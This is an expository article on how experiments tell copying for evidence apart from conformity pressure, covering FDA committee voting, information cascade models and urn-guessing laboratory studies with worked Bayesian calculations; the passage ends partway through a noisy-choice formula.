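# Experimental Designs That Separate Informational Herding from Conformity Pressure

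## Two reasons for copying others, and why behaviour alone does not tell them apart

People who can see what others have chosen often make the same choice. They may copy because the others seem to know something, so that their choices count as evidence. Economists call this informational herding. People may also copy to gain approval or to avoid the ridicule, lost promotion or long argument that disagreement can bring, and psychologists call this conformity pressure. Since both motives can produce exactly the same choices, researchers design experiments that change one while holding the other fixed. They began with people and now also test AI agents, which may read one another's answers before giving their own.

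Votes on new medicines illustrate the problem. Until August 2007, the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted aloud in turn, and each member explained their vote in front of the others. Suppose a member has read the trial data and leans towards no, but says yes after six colleagues have done so. She may have concluded that six competent people had noticed something she had missed. Or she may still think the drug is unsafe but not have wanted to be alone in saying so, in front of patients who had come to ask for its approval. The transcript is the same in both cases. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) raised both worries: later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, and a "passionate public" in the room might make matters worse.

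The agency's remedy was to have everyone vote at once and to read out the names and votes shortly afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, reports that about 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote before the change and about 26% after it. The drop does not measure either motive separately, because members who cannot see how others voted can neither learn from those votes nor fall in line with them.

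Statistical modelling does not get around this. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that around half of the panelists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the votes cast in sequence were in fact herd votes. But Newham and Midjord built their model around experts who want to match a correct answer and who each hold a private clue to it. The 9% is an estimate of how much copying took place if the experts copied for evidence, which leaves open whether they did. There is also a third candidate. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* traces most of the drop in unanimity to the discussions before the vote, which ranged more widely once members knew that they would get no hints from each other's votes. With the breadth of discussion held constant, the direct effect of the voting rule fell by more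 than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. (All the committees switched on the same date, so this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group.)

### Evidence and expectations

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gives the standard definitions. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence, or conformity pressure, is an influence to conform with another's "positive expectations", which are expectations that bring good feeling and solidarity when a person meets them and alienation when she does not.

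Either reason for copying can occur without the other. People say things they disbelieve to agree with those around them, and they also accept an opponent's claim as true without wanting to agree with him. Deutsch and Gerard also gave a nonsocial example, in which someone judges which of two lines is longer and then an instrument she believes is infallible indicates the other line. She may well change her mind, though she has no social reason to agree with the instrument.

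Deutsch and Gerard complained that earlier experimenters had lumped both kinds of influence together as "group" influence. They had in mind, among others, Solomon Asch's studies, now the textbook demonstration of conformity. In these studies, the experimenter's confederates unanimously named the wrong line in an easy matching task, and the one real participant had to answer aloud after them. Deutsch and Gerard thought that both kinds of influence were at work, since a unanimous answer from a group with no apparent reason to lie is also strong evidence. In their view, this evidence was not overwhelming because participants could see the lines for themselves.

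### How copying for evidence turns into a cascade

Two papers from 1992 used a little probability theory to show that even people who only want the truth can go on copying a mistaken crowd for a long time.

Suppose each committee member has a private signal: evidence that only she sees, with a known chance *q* of pointing to the right answer. She also sees the public history, which is the list of votes before hers. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two. In words, start from how likely each answer looked beforehand, and shift towards the answer that makes the new evidence less surprising. In odds form this is a multiplication:

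$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no})}$$

A signal for yes multiplies the odds on yes by *q*/(1 − *q*), and a signal for no divides them by the same number. If signals are right two times in three, that number is 2.

Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and the first two members vote yes. The first must have had a yes signal. If we assume that a member whose evidence balances exactly follows her own signal, the second must have had one too. The third member has a no signal. Her odds on yes are 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, which gives yes a posterior probability of two thirds, so she votes yes against her own signal. If her signal had been yes, the odds would have been 8 to 1 and she would also have voted yes.

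The fourth member therefore learns nothing from her vote. He faces the same odds as the third member and does the same, as does every later member. This is an informational cascade, which *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines as the point where it is optimal to follow the previous person regardless of one's own information. In the paper's version, a member with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which makes the second yes weaker evidence. The third member's odds are then 5 to 4 instead of 2 to 1, and she still follows.

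Cascades start early and are often wrong. Even with very noisy signals, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. If each signal is right two times in three, the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give about a 29% chance of ending in the wrong cascade, compared with a 33% chance of error for one person deciding alone. The thousandth person in line is therefore barely more likely to be right than the first, even though pooling all thousand signals would almost certainly give the right answer.

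*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows that the prior odds favour A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine have signals for B, but the one with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal for B cancels the first diner's signal for A, which returns the odds to 51 to 49, so she goes to A too. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. The same is true of everyone after them, so all hundred eat at A. None of them cares what the others think of them, so unanimity by itself is poor evidence of conformity pressure.

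### Copying to be well thought of

People with a reputational motive care how others will judge them when they speak. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) distinguish this from the informational motive. A person in an informational cascade wants to know the dominant view because she takes it as a guide to the truth, while a person in a reputational cascade wants to know what the community will think of him if he fails to endorse that view.

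The economist Timur Kuran calls the result preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". Kuran and Sunstein add knowledge falsification, which is misrepresenting one's beliefs about facts. They illustrate both with Love Canal, a contaminated site in New York State that caused a national scare. An official falsifies knowledge if he endorses a report of grave danger while knowing of data that make it suspect. He falsifies a preference if he also approves a relocation plan that he considers ludicrous. A secret ballot would then show less support for the plan than the public record does.

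People can conform without being threatened. Some go along to avoid explaining themselves, since the burden of proof falls on the sceptic. Others adjust their stated views now in case the majority later turns on those who were calm, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. A speaker quoted in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask* recalled that, in drug reviews, experts would voice concerns about the evidence for some drugs in private, but almost none would do so at a microphone.

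The reputational motive and preference falsification both belong under conformity pressure. The reputational motive is a reason for giving way, and preference falsification is what giving way looks like. Neither requires the person's private belief to change, even when the reputation at stake is for being right. *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* (Neill, 2005) summarises economic models in which investment managers follow the herd although they believe they could have earned more by acting differently. Banerjee distinguished his diners, whose only reward is the meal, from these managers, who gain by convincing an employer that they are right.

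Even a long sequence of choices does not, in general, reveal which of the two reasons people had for copying. In Cristina Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui's model of unpopular norms, people want to side with the majority's preference and have to infer it from what others do. Neill points out that, once people can give extra weight to their own preference, this model is formally identical to an informational cascade, with that weight in the place of signal accuracy. If the equations are the same, no amount of data on who chose what, and in which order, can distinguish the models, so something else about the situation has to vary.

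### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for four such changes, each starting from a person who is following a crowd.

| What changes | If she follows for evidence | If she follows under conformity pressure |
|---|---|---|
| She learns that the crowd has no information | She stops; uninformed choices leave her odds where they were | She continues, so long as the crowd still expects agreement |
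| Her answer becomes private, but she still sees the crowd's | She continues as before | She reverts to what she believes |
| Her own evidence gets stronger | She stops once it outweighs the crowd's | She continues if disapproval costs her more than a wrong answer does |
| New public evidence against the crowd arrives | She can switch at once, however long the run of agreement | Her belief may change, but her public answer holds until dissent is cheap |

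Designs that use an uninformed crowd or private answers give the sharpest contrasts, because informational herding and conformity pressure predict opposite results. But both designs depend on what the participant believes. A participant who suspects that the "uninformed" crowd knows something has a reason to follow it, and one who doubts that her answer is private may still feel pressure to conform.

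Strengthening her own evidence is a much weaker test. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who are unsure of their own judgement to be more open to both kinds of influence, since someone with little confidence in an answer also has little commitment to defending it. Either explanation could therefore account for a drop in following as her evidence improves. Making the task harder for everybody gives results that are even more difficult to interpret. She trusts herself less, but she also has reason to trust the others less, and Deutsch and Gerard expected doubts about the others to reduce informational influence.

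The predictions for new public evidence come from Bikhchandani and colleagues, who argued that cascades are brittle while other kinds of conformity are rigid. A cascade depends on the signals of its first few members, however many people join later. In the coin-toss version of the committee example, a member with a no signal still faces odds of 5 to 4 in favour of yes after a hundred yes votes. A public report that shifts the odds towards no by slightly more than a factor of 1.25 is enough to make her vote no. Such a report can be weaker than a single member's private signal, which shifts the odds by a factor of 2. Conformity that comes from sanctions or a taste for conforming instead grows more robust as more people join.

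In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues concede an exception to this contrast. In Kuran's (1989) account of revolutions, behaviour that rests on sanctions can also tip after a small disturbance, if conditions are right. So although a sudden collapse of agreement suggests a cascade, some collapses happen because people who never believed in the consensus have found that they can say so.

### Why the motive matters

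The two kinds of copying need different remedies, and Kuran and Sunstein proposed one for each. An easily accessible scientific database was meant to make people depend less on popular perceptions of risk, and government structures were meant to insulate civil servants from public pressure. Better data would not help officials who already know the data but are afraid to cite them, and people who sincerely trust a mistaken crowd would vote for the same mistake even in a secret ballot.

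The FDA's reform fits neither remedy neatly. The agency considered secret ballots generally inappropriate because it thought the public should be able to identify each expert with her opinion. Members therefore stopped seeing each other's votes but still voted under their own names, before the same audience. This gave some relief to members who were afraid of their colleagues, but very little to those who were afraid of the public.

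In practice the two motives are usually mixed, and Kuran and Sunstein regard purely informational cascades as the exception. The motives also reinforce each other. When people hide their doubts, listeners hear fewer doubts and take the silence as evidence. Even listeners who suspect that some of the agreement is feigned tend not to discount it enough. As more people become sincerely convinced, open disagreement becomes riskier, so more people hide their doubts. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a Love Canal resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. As fewer of her neighbours are willing to say the same, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Preference falsification does not change the speaker's own belief at the moment of speaking, but over months it can change everyone's beliefs, including the speaker's.

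Occasionally the two motives favour opposite responses. Kuran and Sunstein describe a notoriously unscrupulous and politically powerful lobbyist who announces that a spill is harmless. Listeners have less reason to believe him because of his record, but they benefit from agreeing with him in public because he is powerful. An official who then endorses the claim was probably not persuaded by the evidence.

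## Running an urn-guessing experiment

To judge whether someone was right to follow a crowd, an experimenter has to know how good that person's own evidence was and how much evidence the crowd's choices provided. Nobody knows either about an FDA panelist. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) supplied the evidence themselves. Their subjects drew balls from an urn and took turns guessing which of two urns it was. Since the experimenters knew the contents of both urns and saw every ball, they could work out what each subject should have believed when she guessed.

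### One period of the game

Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*. Urn B holds two *b* balls and one *a*. A period runs as follows:

1. A throw of a die selects one of the urns, with even odds. The subjects do not learn which.
2. Six subjects take turns in a random order. The subject whose turn it is draws one ball, looks at it privately and puts it back.
3. She guesses A or B. An announcer tells the others her guess, but not her ball.
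4. After the sixth guess, the experimenter reveals the urn. Everyone who guessed right earns 2 dollars, and the rest earn nothing.

Each session had 15 periods, and 72 subjects took part in all.

The ball is a private signal with *q* = 2/3, and *q* is the same for everyone because each subject puts her ball back. The guesses before hers are the public history. Because the order is random, a subject sometimes goes first and sees only her ball, and sometimes goes last and also sees five earlier guesses. Her guesses when she goes first serve as a solo baseline, since they show how often she fails to name the urn her ball makes more likely when she has seen no other guesses.

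The experimenter pays subjects only for correct guesses. Agreeing with the others earns nothing in itself, so a subject who cares only about her earnings should treat their guesses purely as evidence. Paying for correct guesses also makes people more careful. Anderson (2001), in *Payoff Effects in Information Cascade Experiments*, found that subjects paid for each correct guess made fewer errors than subjects paid a flat fee. Doubling the reward did not reduce errors further, so small stakes seem to be enough.

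In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the result under the same payment rule, then ran sessions that rewarded agreement with the majority. The University of Virginia has an online version of the game in which players get a private signal of a "Red" or "Blue" event and predict it in sequence.

### Why a lead of two choices starts a cascade

Suppose the first two subjects guess A, and the third draws a *b*. If subjects with balanced evidence guess according to their own ball, her posterior probability for A is 2/3, the same as the third committee member's in the earlier example.

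Now assume instead that a subject with balanced evidence guesses at random. The second A may then have come from a *b* ball and a lucky toss. If the urn is A, the chance that the second subject says A is 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. If it is B, the chance is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Multiplying the chances of the first guess, the second guess and the *b* ball under each urn gives

$$P(\text{A}\mid \text{A, A, }b)=\frac{\frac23\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac13}{\frac23\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac23}=\frac{5}{5+4}=\frac59$$

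The third subject should guess A on either assumption, but guessing B costs her an average of 67 cents if the posterior is 2/3 and 22 cents if it is 5/9. Anyone interpreting subjects' mistakes has to keep in mind that some cost little.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, show that a subject can reduce a history of any length to one number, the lead of one answer over the other. An A followed by a B cancels out, leaving the next subject in the same position as the first. If the lead is one, a ball that conflicts with it makes the evidence even. Once the lead reaches two, a conflicting ball can no longer offset it and a cascade begins, so a longer lead carries no more information than a lead of two.

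The table shows this for a subject who assumes that others guess according to their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced. It also shows what a subject would do if she simply liked to agree with the crowd.

| Lead of the crowd's answer | Her own ball | Chance that the crowd is right | Best guess for the money | Guess if she likes agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Supports it | 4/5 | The crowd's | The crowd's |
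| One | Conflicts | 1/2 | Either | The crowd's |
| Two or more | Supports it | 8/9 | The crowd's | The crowd's |
| Two or more | Conflicts | 2/3 | The crowd's | The crowd's |

The two motives can predict different guesses in only one row of the table, and that row does not include the cascade. When earlier guesses favour one urn by two, a subject who chooses that urn even though her own ball suggests the other is following the evidence, but a person who hates to stand out would make the same choice.

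Six subjects are enough to produce many cascades. If everyone follows the model, the first two guesses agree in 5 out of 9 periods. By the time the fifth subject chooses, one urn has led by two guesses in about 80% of periods.

### What the subjects did

Anderson and Holt called this the symmetric design because the urns are mirror images. They also ran sessions with asymmetric urns to see whether subjects were doing more than counting guesses. In the symmetric sessions, a cascade was possible in 56 periods and formed in 41.

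Only the critical trials, in which the crowd's answer conflicts with the subject's own ball, are informative, because when the two agree we can't tell which she followed. When Bayes' rule favoured ignoring the ball, subjects followed the crowd 74% of the time and their own ball the other 26%.

That 26% is too high to be explained by carelessness alone. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, point out that subjects in the same experiment guessed against a cascade only about 5% of the time when their own ball supported it. Careless mistakes should be about equally common in both situations. The extra deviations suggest that people give their own ball more weight than the arithmetic justifies, or trust other people's guesses less. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found the same tendency in 30,683 decisions from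 13 cascade experiments. Whatever its cause, this tendency is evidence against the idea that people in these experiments are too eager to agree.

Anderson and Holt also measured how much the subjects gained from one another's guesses. Their efficiency measure compares the expected earnings from the guesses that subjects made with two benchmarks:

$$\text{efficiency}=100\times\frac{\text{actual guesses}-\text{random guesses}}{\text{best possible guesses}-\text{random guesses}}$$

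Each term is a sum of expected earnings, given the information the subject had at the time, so luck doesn't affect the score. A subject who guesses A when its posterior probability is 2/3 gets full credit even if the urn turns out to be B. Random guessing scores 0, and always choosing the more probable urn scores 100.

The subjects' efficiency was 91.4%, compared with the 72.1% they would have scored had they all relied on their private draws alone. The gap looks large partly because the efficiency scale magnifies small differences in accuracy. In the model, six perfect Bayesians are right 72.7% of the time on average across the six positions, compared with 66.7% for people who follow their own draw and 50% for people who guess at random. An efficiency of 91.4% corresponds to being right about 71% of the time, so paying attention to the others added roughly four correct guesses in every hundred.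 Subjects could depart from Bayes' rule in a quarter of the difficult cases and still score above 90% because departures in those cases lowered their efficiency only slightly.

Six-person sequences make cascades look more stable than they are. In theory, a cascade lasts forever unless new information arrives from outside. Goeree and colleagues ran the game with sequences of 20 and 40 people, using urns with the same two-to-one ratio of balls and less informative urns with a 5-to-4 ratio. A cascade began in every sequence, but it survived to the end in only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40. After six choices, about half of the two-to-one sequences had an unbroken cascade, not far below the 64% in Anderson and Holt's data. Most of these cascades would have broken in longer sequences.

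The breaks were not random either. The person who broke a cascade held a conflicting ball 84% of the time, so a break gave later subjects information about the urn, and they appear to have used it. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in more than 21% of cases, whereas fewer than 6% of broken correct cascades were followed by a wrong one. An experimenter therefore needs many more than six subjects to study how long people keep following, though six are enough to study why a person follows at a given moment.

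### Keeping social pressure out of the room

Anderson and Holt tried to remove the social reasons for agreeing. Otherwise, a subject who disliked being the odd one out might have guessed A after two other As without considering the urn, and they would have counted her as part of a rational cascade. A run of identical guesses would then have been weak evidence of inference. Partitions kept the subjects from seeing one another, the announcer read out their guesses for them, and private payment kept the others from learning how well each had done.

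The same precautions also addressed the risk that subjects would learn more about each other's draws than the guesses revealed. Anderson and Holt had seen this possibility in a classroom demonstration of the game, where voice and visual cues may have given away information about what people had drawn. Such leaks are unrelated to conformity, but they can invalidate the calculation of what a subject should believe.

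Suppose the second subject draws a *b* after hearing an A, then pauses and frowns before saying A. The third subject also has a *b* and has noticed the pause. If he correctly infers that she drew a *b*, he has evidence of one *a* and two *b* balls, and his posterior for A is 1/3. The experimenter has recorded only A, A, *b*, which gives a posterior of 2/3 or 5/9. The third subject's guess of B is rational given what he knows, but the experimenter counts it as an irrational break from a cascade. Leaks can also make subjects look too willing to follow others, for instance when a confident tone makes a lead of one stronger evidence than the experimenter assumes.

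In *Classroom Games*, Anderson and Holt (1996) published a version for teachers that needs only a coin, some marbles and three cups. Centre College's *Information Cascades* explains that the instructor tips the contents of the chosen cup into a third cup out of sight, so that students can't tell which cup was chosen by looking at it. Each student draws with her back to the class and always waits five seconds before announcing a prediction, so that hesitation cannot influence the others. Goeree and colleagues went further, running all interaction through computers and allowing no other communication.

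These measures reduce conformity pressure but don't eliminate it. The other subjects in Anderson and Holt's experiment still heard every guess, and a person who is very sensitive to disagreement might feel uncomfortable being the only one to guess B, even from behind a partition. A partition also doesn't remove a habit of agreeing that people bring from outside the experiment. It was therefore worth checking whether subjects still had any preference for agreeing with others.

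### The tie trials

The check uses tie trials, the only row of the table in which agreement costs a subject no money on average. In these trials, the private and public evidence balance exactly. The simplest case is a second subject who has heard an A and drawn a *b*. Each urn is equally likely, so she expects to earn 1 dollar whichever she names. She can therefore act on even a slight preference for agreeing with the person before her without lowering her expected earnings.

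In 57 of the 68 tie trials, the subject guessed according to her own draw. Subjects with no preference either way would have chosen at random and done so about 34 times, and subjects who preferred to agree with others would have done so less often. Subjects followed the crowd in 16% of the tie trials, compared with 74% of the trials where the evidence favoured the crowd. Goeree and colleagues found almost the same result in their longer sequences, where 85% of the subjects with balanced evidence followed their own draw.

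This is good evidence against the explanation that Anderson and Holt's subjects followed one another because they liked to agree. That preference should have shown up most clearly in ties, where agreeing did not lower their expected earnings. This result also changes the posterior of 5/9, which assumed that people guess at random in a tie, because they mostly did not. If 16% of second subjects with a *b* say A, the posterior after A, A, *b* is about 62%, and a third subject who says B gives up about 48 cents on average.

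The test provides much less evidence about conformity pressure in general. The subjects sat behind partitions and an announcer read out their guesses, so Anderson and Holt measured the desire to agree after removing most of the reasons for it. We can't tell from the 57 choices how the same people would answer face to face, as Asch's subjects did, or in front of an angry audience. To find out, a researcher would have to make subjects answer in front of an audience while keeping the urn task the same.

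The earlier guessers in a tie trial are also few or divided. With these urns, the evidence can balance only when one color leads by a single guess, so the subject has seen either one earlier guess or a split of 2 to 1 or 3 to 2. If everyone follows the model and sticks to their own ball in a tie, about three in five ties involve the second subject, who would be disagreeing with just one person. A unanimous group of three or more never appears in a tie trial, because it would already have started a cascade. If people mind disagreeing with a united group much more than they mind disagreeing with one stranger, tie trials would not detect that stronger reluctance.

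A further difficulty is that the ties are not exact. The calculation assumes that the first subject's guess always matches her ball, but people make mistakes. Suppose she names the wrong urn for her ball 5% of the time, roughly the rate at which subjects went against both their own ball and a cascade. Her guess is then right 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. The second subject's own ball is still right two times in three, so it is slightly better evidence. When the two conflict, the urn indicated by the second subject's ball has a probability of about 52%, and agreeing with the first subject costs 7 cents on average.

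Seven cents is not much, but a tie trial is only useful if even a tiny preference can decide the choice. The second subject's choice also depends on how often she thinks others make mistakes. If she thinks they do so one time in five, she should expect a 57% chance of being right by following her own ball, and agreeing would cost her 29 cents. At that price, a person with a modest taste for agreement might well follow her own draw. The tie trials therefore set a rough upper limit on the taste for agreement under these conditions, but they cannot show that it was zero.

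Some subjects may also have followed their own draw to help later subjects, who learn more from a guess based on a new ball than from one that copies the previous guess. If everyone follows their own ball in a tie, the chance that a cascade settles on the wrong urn is 20%, compared with 29% if they toss a coin.

March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, tested whether people act on this. They ran two sequences of subjects side by side, both of which saw the same public history. In the first part of the experiment, everyone also had a private draw of the same quality as Anderson and Holt's. Only guesses in the observed sequence became public. A subject who cared only about her own earnings would behave the same way in either sequence. Observed subjects went against their own signal significantly less often than unobserved ones when the monetary incentive to follow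 the crowd was only moderate. When the incentive was strong, there was no difference.

Subjects whose guesses others could see were less inclined to follow, which is the reverse of what conformity pressure predicts. March and Ziegelmeyer attribute this to altruism. In a second experiment, they showed subjects the signals behind the public guesses at the end of each round, and the difference grew. In the tie trials, altruism may therefore have worked against any taste for agreement. A subject who wants to agree, but wants slightly more to help the others, follows her own draw and appears to have no wish to agree. An experimenter can avoid this by using subjects whose guesses nobody will see, or by testing for ties in the last position, where there is no one left to help.

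Finally, someone can pass the tie test without weighing any evidence. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices in their experiment much better than Bayes' rule did. A person who always names the urn her own ball points to will follow her draw in every tie trial, even if she has never considered what the other guesses were worth as evidence. Not all of Anderson and Holt's subjects can have done this, because they went against their own ball in 74% of the cases where the crowd had the better evidence. But subjects could have reached 74% either by counting the guesses for each urn or by reasoning about probabilities, since both methods give the same answer in the symmetric design.

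## Checking whether urn followers are reasoning from evidence

Counting is one of several shortcuts that can produce the same choices as Bayes' rule with Anderson and Holt's symmetric urns. Copying the majority also works once one urn leads by at least two predictions. Subjects can simply follow their own ball when earlier predictions are evenly split or agree with it. To find out which rule people follow, an experimenter needs cases in which the rules lead to different choices.

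Subjects who copy others more than Bayes' rule justifies may be responding to social pressure, or they may be making mistakes in reasoning from the evidence. Before attributing the excess to pressure, researchers need to know what mistakes people make when there is none.

### Urns that make counting go wrong

Anderson and Holt's asymmetric urns provide such cases. Urn A holds six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B holds five *a* balls and two *b*. Since *a* balls are common in both urns, drawing one multiplies the odds on A by only 1.2. Drawing a *b* halves the odds on A, because a *b* is twice as likely to come from urn B as from urn A.

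Suppose a subject has inferred two *a* balls from earlier guesses and then draws a *b*. Each *a* multiplies the odds on A by 1.2 and each *b* halves them, so the odds are 1.2 × 1.2 × ½ = 0.72, a probability of 42%. She should therefore guess B, although a count of the balls favours A by two to one. It takes four *a* balls to outweigh one *b*. A cascade can also start after one guess. If the first subject says B, the second should say B even if she draws an *a*, although someone counting balls would see a tie.

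Huck and Oechssler reanalyzed the data from these sessions. Bayes' rule matched 78.8% of the decisions, and "follow your own signal" matched 71.8%. Many of those decisions were easy, so they picked out the 79 in which Bayes' rule and counting gave different answers.

| | Guess agreed with Bayes' rule | Guess disagreed with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own ball | 21 | 31 |
| Went against own ball | 18 | 9 |

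Of the 79 guesses, 39 agreed with Bayes' rule and the other 40 with counting, so neither rule did much better than a coin toss. More guesses, 52, matched the subject's own ball. Subjects followed Bayes' rule in 21 of the 30 guesses where it pointed to the same urn as their ball, but in only 18 of the 49 where it required going against the ball.

Mistakes in these hard decisions also cost participants little. In the example above, guessing A costs an average of 33 cents, and with three *a* balls and one *b* it costs 15 cents. Some of the poor performance may therefore be carelessness about small sums.

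Subjects could have got a perfect score on the asymmetric urns without using Bayes' rule. Huck and Oechssler point out that a subject could compare the share of *b* balls so far with the share in each urn, 1/7 or 2/7, and pick the closer one. One *b* in four balls is closer to 2/7, and one in five is closer to 1/7. This shortcut gives the same answer as Bayes' rule in every case that could arise in the experiment, and is much easier to apply.

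A person who matches frequencies, or even one who just counts, is treating other people's guesses as evidence about the urn. Both methods show informational influence, even if the arithmetic is crude, so the difference between them hardly matters for identifying motive. The exact rule matters when a researcher wants to say how much following is too much.

### An exam question about cascades

Huck and Oechssler also ran their own experiment as part of the final exam in a microeconomics course that had covered Bayesian decision making. Each of 63 students got one of three tasks. The rational answer earned four points, about 5% of the course grade, and a good explanation earned another four.

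The earlier decision makers were hypothetical, and the exam paper stated that all of them had decided rationally. This removed a difficulty with the live game, where a subject may ignore someone's guess because they doubt that person's competence. The marking scheme also removed the problem of small stakes. Students got points for the rational answer whatever the true state, so a mistake in a close case lost them as many points as one in an obvious case.

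In every task, the prior probability that A was correct was 49%. The slight tilt towards B means that the evidence never balances exactly.

| Task | Earlier choices and signal accuracy | Student's own signal and accuracy | Rational choice | Students who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (0.90) | *a* (0.90) | B | 6 of 21 |
| 2 | A, A (0.60) | *b* (0.65) | A | 7 of 21 |
| 3 | B, B, B, B (0.60) | *a* (0.65) | A | 16 of 21 |

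To solve Task 2, a student first has to work out what the two earlier people saw. The first chose A, so he must have had an *a* signal. Had the second had a *b*, it would have cancelled the first person's *a* and left the odds slightly in favour of B, so she must have had an *a* too. The student therefore has two *a* signals with an accuracy of 0.60 and her own *b* signal with an accuracy of 0.65:

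$$P(\text{A}\mid a,a,b)=\frac{0.6^2\times0.35\times0.49}{0.6^2\times0.35\times0.49+0.4^2\times0.65\times0.51}=0.5379$$

She should choose A, against her own better signal. Two thirds of the students chose B.

Task 3 looks harder, because the student has to notice that the second, third and fourth B choices add no information. Like Banerjee's diners, these three people would have made the same choice with either signal. The student should therefore weigh only one *b* signal, with an accuracy of 0.60, against their own *a* signal, with an accuracy of 0.65, which makes A more likely, at about 54%. Most students got this right, but the rational choice was also the one their own signal pointed to.

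Students joined the crowd in 13 of the 42 cases where they should have, or 31%. Over all three tasks, the rule "follow your own signal" matched 45 of 63 answers, or 71.4%. Huck and Oechssler report that 53% of answers agreed with Bayes' rule, but their counts for the separate tasks add up to 29 of 63, or 46%, and neither figure is distinguishable from guessing.

No student's written explanation gave the correct reasoning for Task 1 or Task 2, and only three did for Task 3. About a quarter of the students tried to apply Bayes' rule but got it wrong, and around 40% considered only their own signal or gave it far too much weight. So some students who gave the Bayesian answer reached it without correct Bayesian reasoning, which their choices alone would not have shown.

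The students answered only once, without feedback, and a word problem may be harder than a game with real balls. But practice doesn't seem to have helped Anderson and Holt's subjects much. By Huck and Oechssler's count, 84 of 108 decisions in the first two rounds agreed with Bayes' rule, and 89 of 108 in the last two.

In all three tasks, the student's signal conflicted with the choices of everyone before her, and she usually followed her signal. With no audience and only hypothetical predecessors, the typical mistake was to follow others too little, so these results don't look like a taste for agreement.

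### Asking for a plan before the signal arrives

Another weakness of the urn game is that a run of identical choices may not be a cascade. Five people in a row may say A because each drew an *a* ball. In a true cascade, they would have said A whichever ball they drew, but the experimenter sees only what each person said with the ball she did draw.

*Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) dealt with this by changing the signals and asking subjects to plan their choices in advance. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) describes the procedure in full. The computer draws a private number for each of eight subjects, with all values between −10 and 10 equally likely. Action A pays 2 dollars if the eight numbers sum to zero or more, and action B pays 2 dollars if the sum is negative. Before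 seeing her own number, each subject learns something about what happened earlier and sets a cutoff. The computer then reveals her number and records A if it is above the cutoff and B if it is below.

Suppose the subjects can see all earlier choices. The first has no choices to observe and should set her cutoff at 0. If she ends up with A, her number was between 0 and 10, or 5 on average. The second subject should therefore choose A unless his own number is below −5. If he also ends up with A, his number was between −5 and 10, which averages 2.5. The third subject should expect the first two numbers to add up to 7.5 and set her cutoff at −7.5. After another A, the next cutoff is −8.75.

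With a cutoff of −7.5, the third subject will choose A seven times in eight. Her choice alone would suggest that she had stopped using her own information, but she would have broken the run with a number such as −9. Only a cutoff of −10 or 10 shows that she would have made the same choice whatever her number was. Perfectly rational subjects never reach those cutoffs in this game, because each further A only halves the remaining distance to −10. They can therefore produce a long run of agreement without ever being in a cascade.

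The cutoff also measures how much weight a subject gives to others' choices. If the second subject has seen the first choose A, a cutoff of −5 means she gives that choice its full weight under Bayes' rule, −2.5 means she gives it half that weight, and 0 means she ignores it. Measuring this with yes-or-no guesses would take many repetitions.

The cutoff doesn't show why a subject gives the others so much weight. She might set a cutoff of −10 after three As because she overestimates what the others knew, or because she wants her action to match theirs when they see it.

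Çelen and colleagues found that people's willingness to follow others can change even when the information stays the same. In one treatment, subjects saw only the action of the person just before them. In another, they saw only that person's advice about which action to take. The adviser earned an extra dollar if the next subject chose correctly, so her best advice was the action she had just taken, and the two treatments should have been equally informative. Subjects were still far more willing to follow the advice than to copy the action.

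Subjects might have thought that advice was better informed than actions, because advisers had seen their own number before giving advice, whereas the action came from a cutoff set beforehand. Çelen and colleagues therefore ran a further treatment in which people saw their number before choosing an action, and advice still had more influence than actions did. Perhaps people feel that an adviser expects them to comply, which would be some normative influence even among anonymous subjects in separate cubicles. Or they may misjudge how informative an action is. The design does not distinguish between these explanations.

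### Allowing for mistakes

The standard theory assumes that everyone always picks the more probable urn, and that everyone knows this. It therefore gives little guidance on what to conclude when a cascade breaks, as more than 90% did in the long sequences that Goeree and colleagues ran.

Their alternative is a noisy-choice model, known to economists as quantal response equilibrium. People in this model make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and they allow for other people's mistakes when interpreting their choices. If a subject's posterior probability for A is π, she guesses A with probability

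$$P(\text{guess A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

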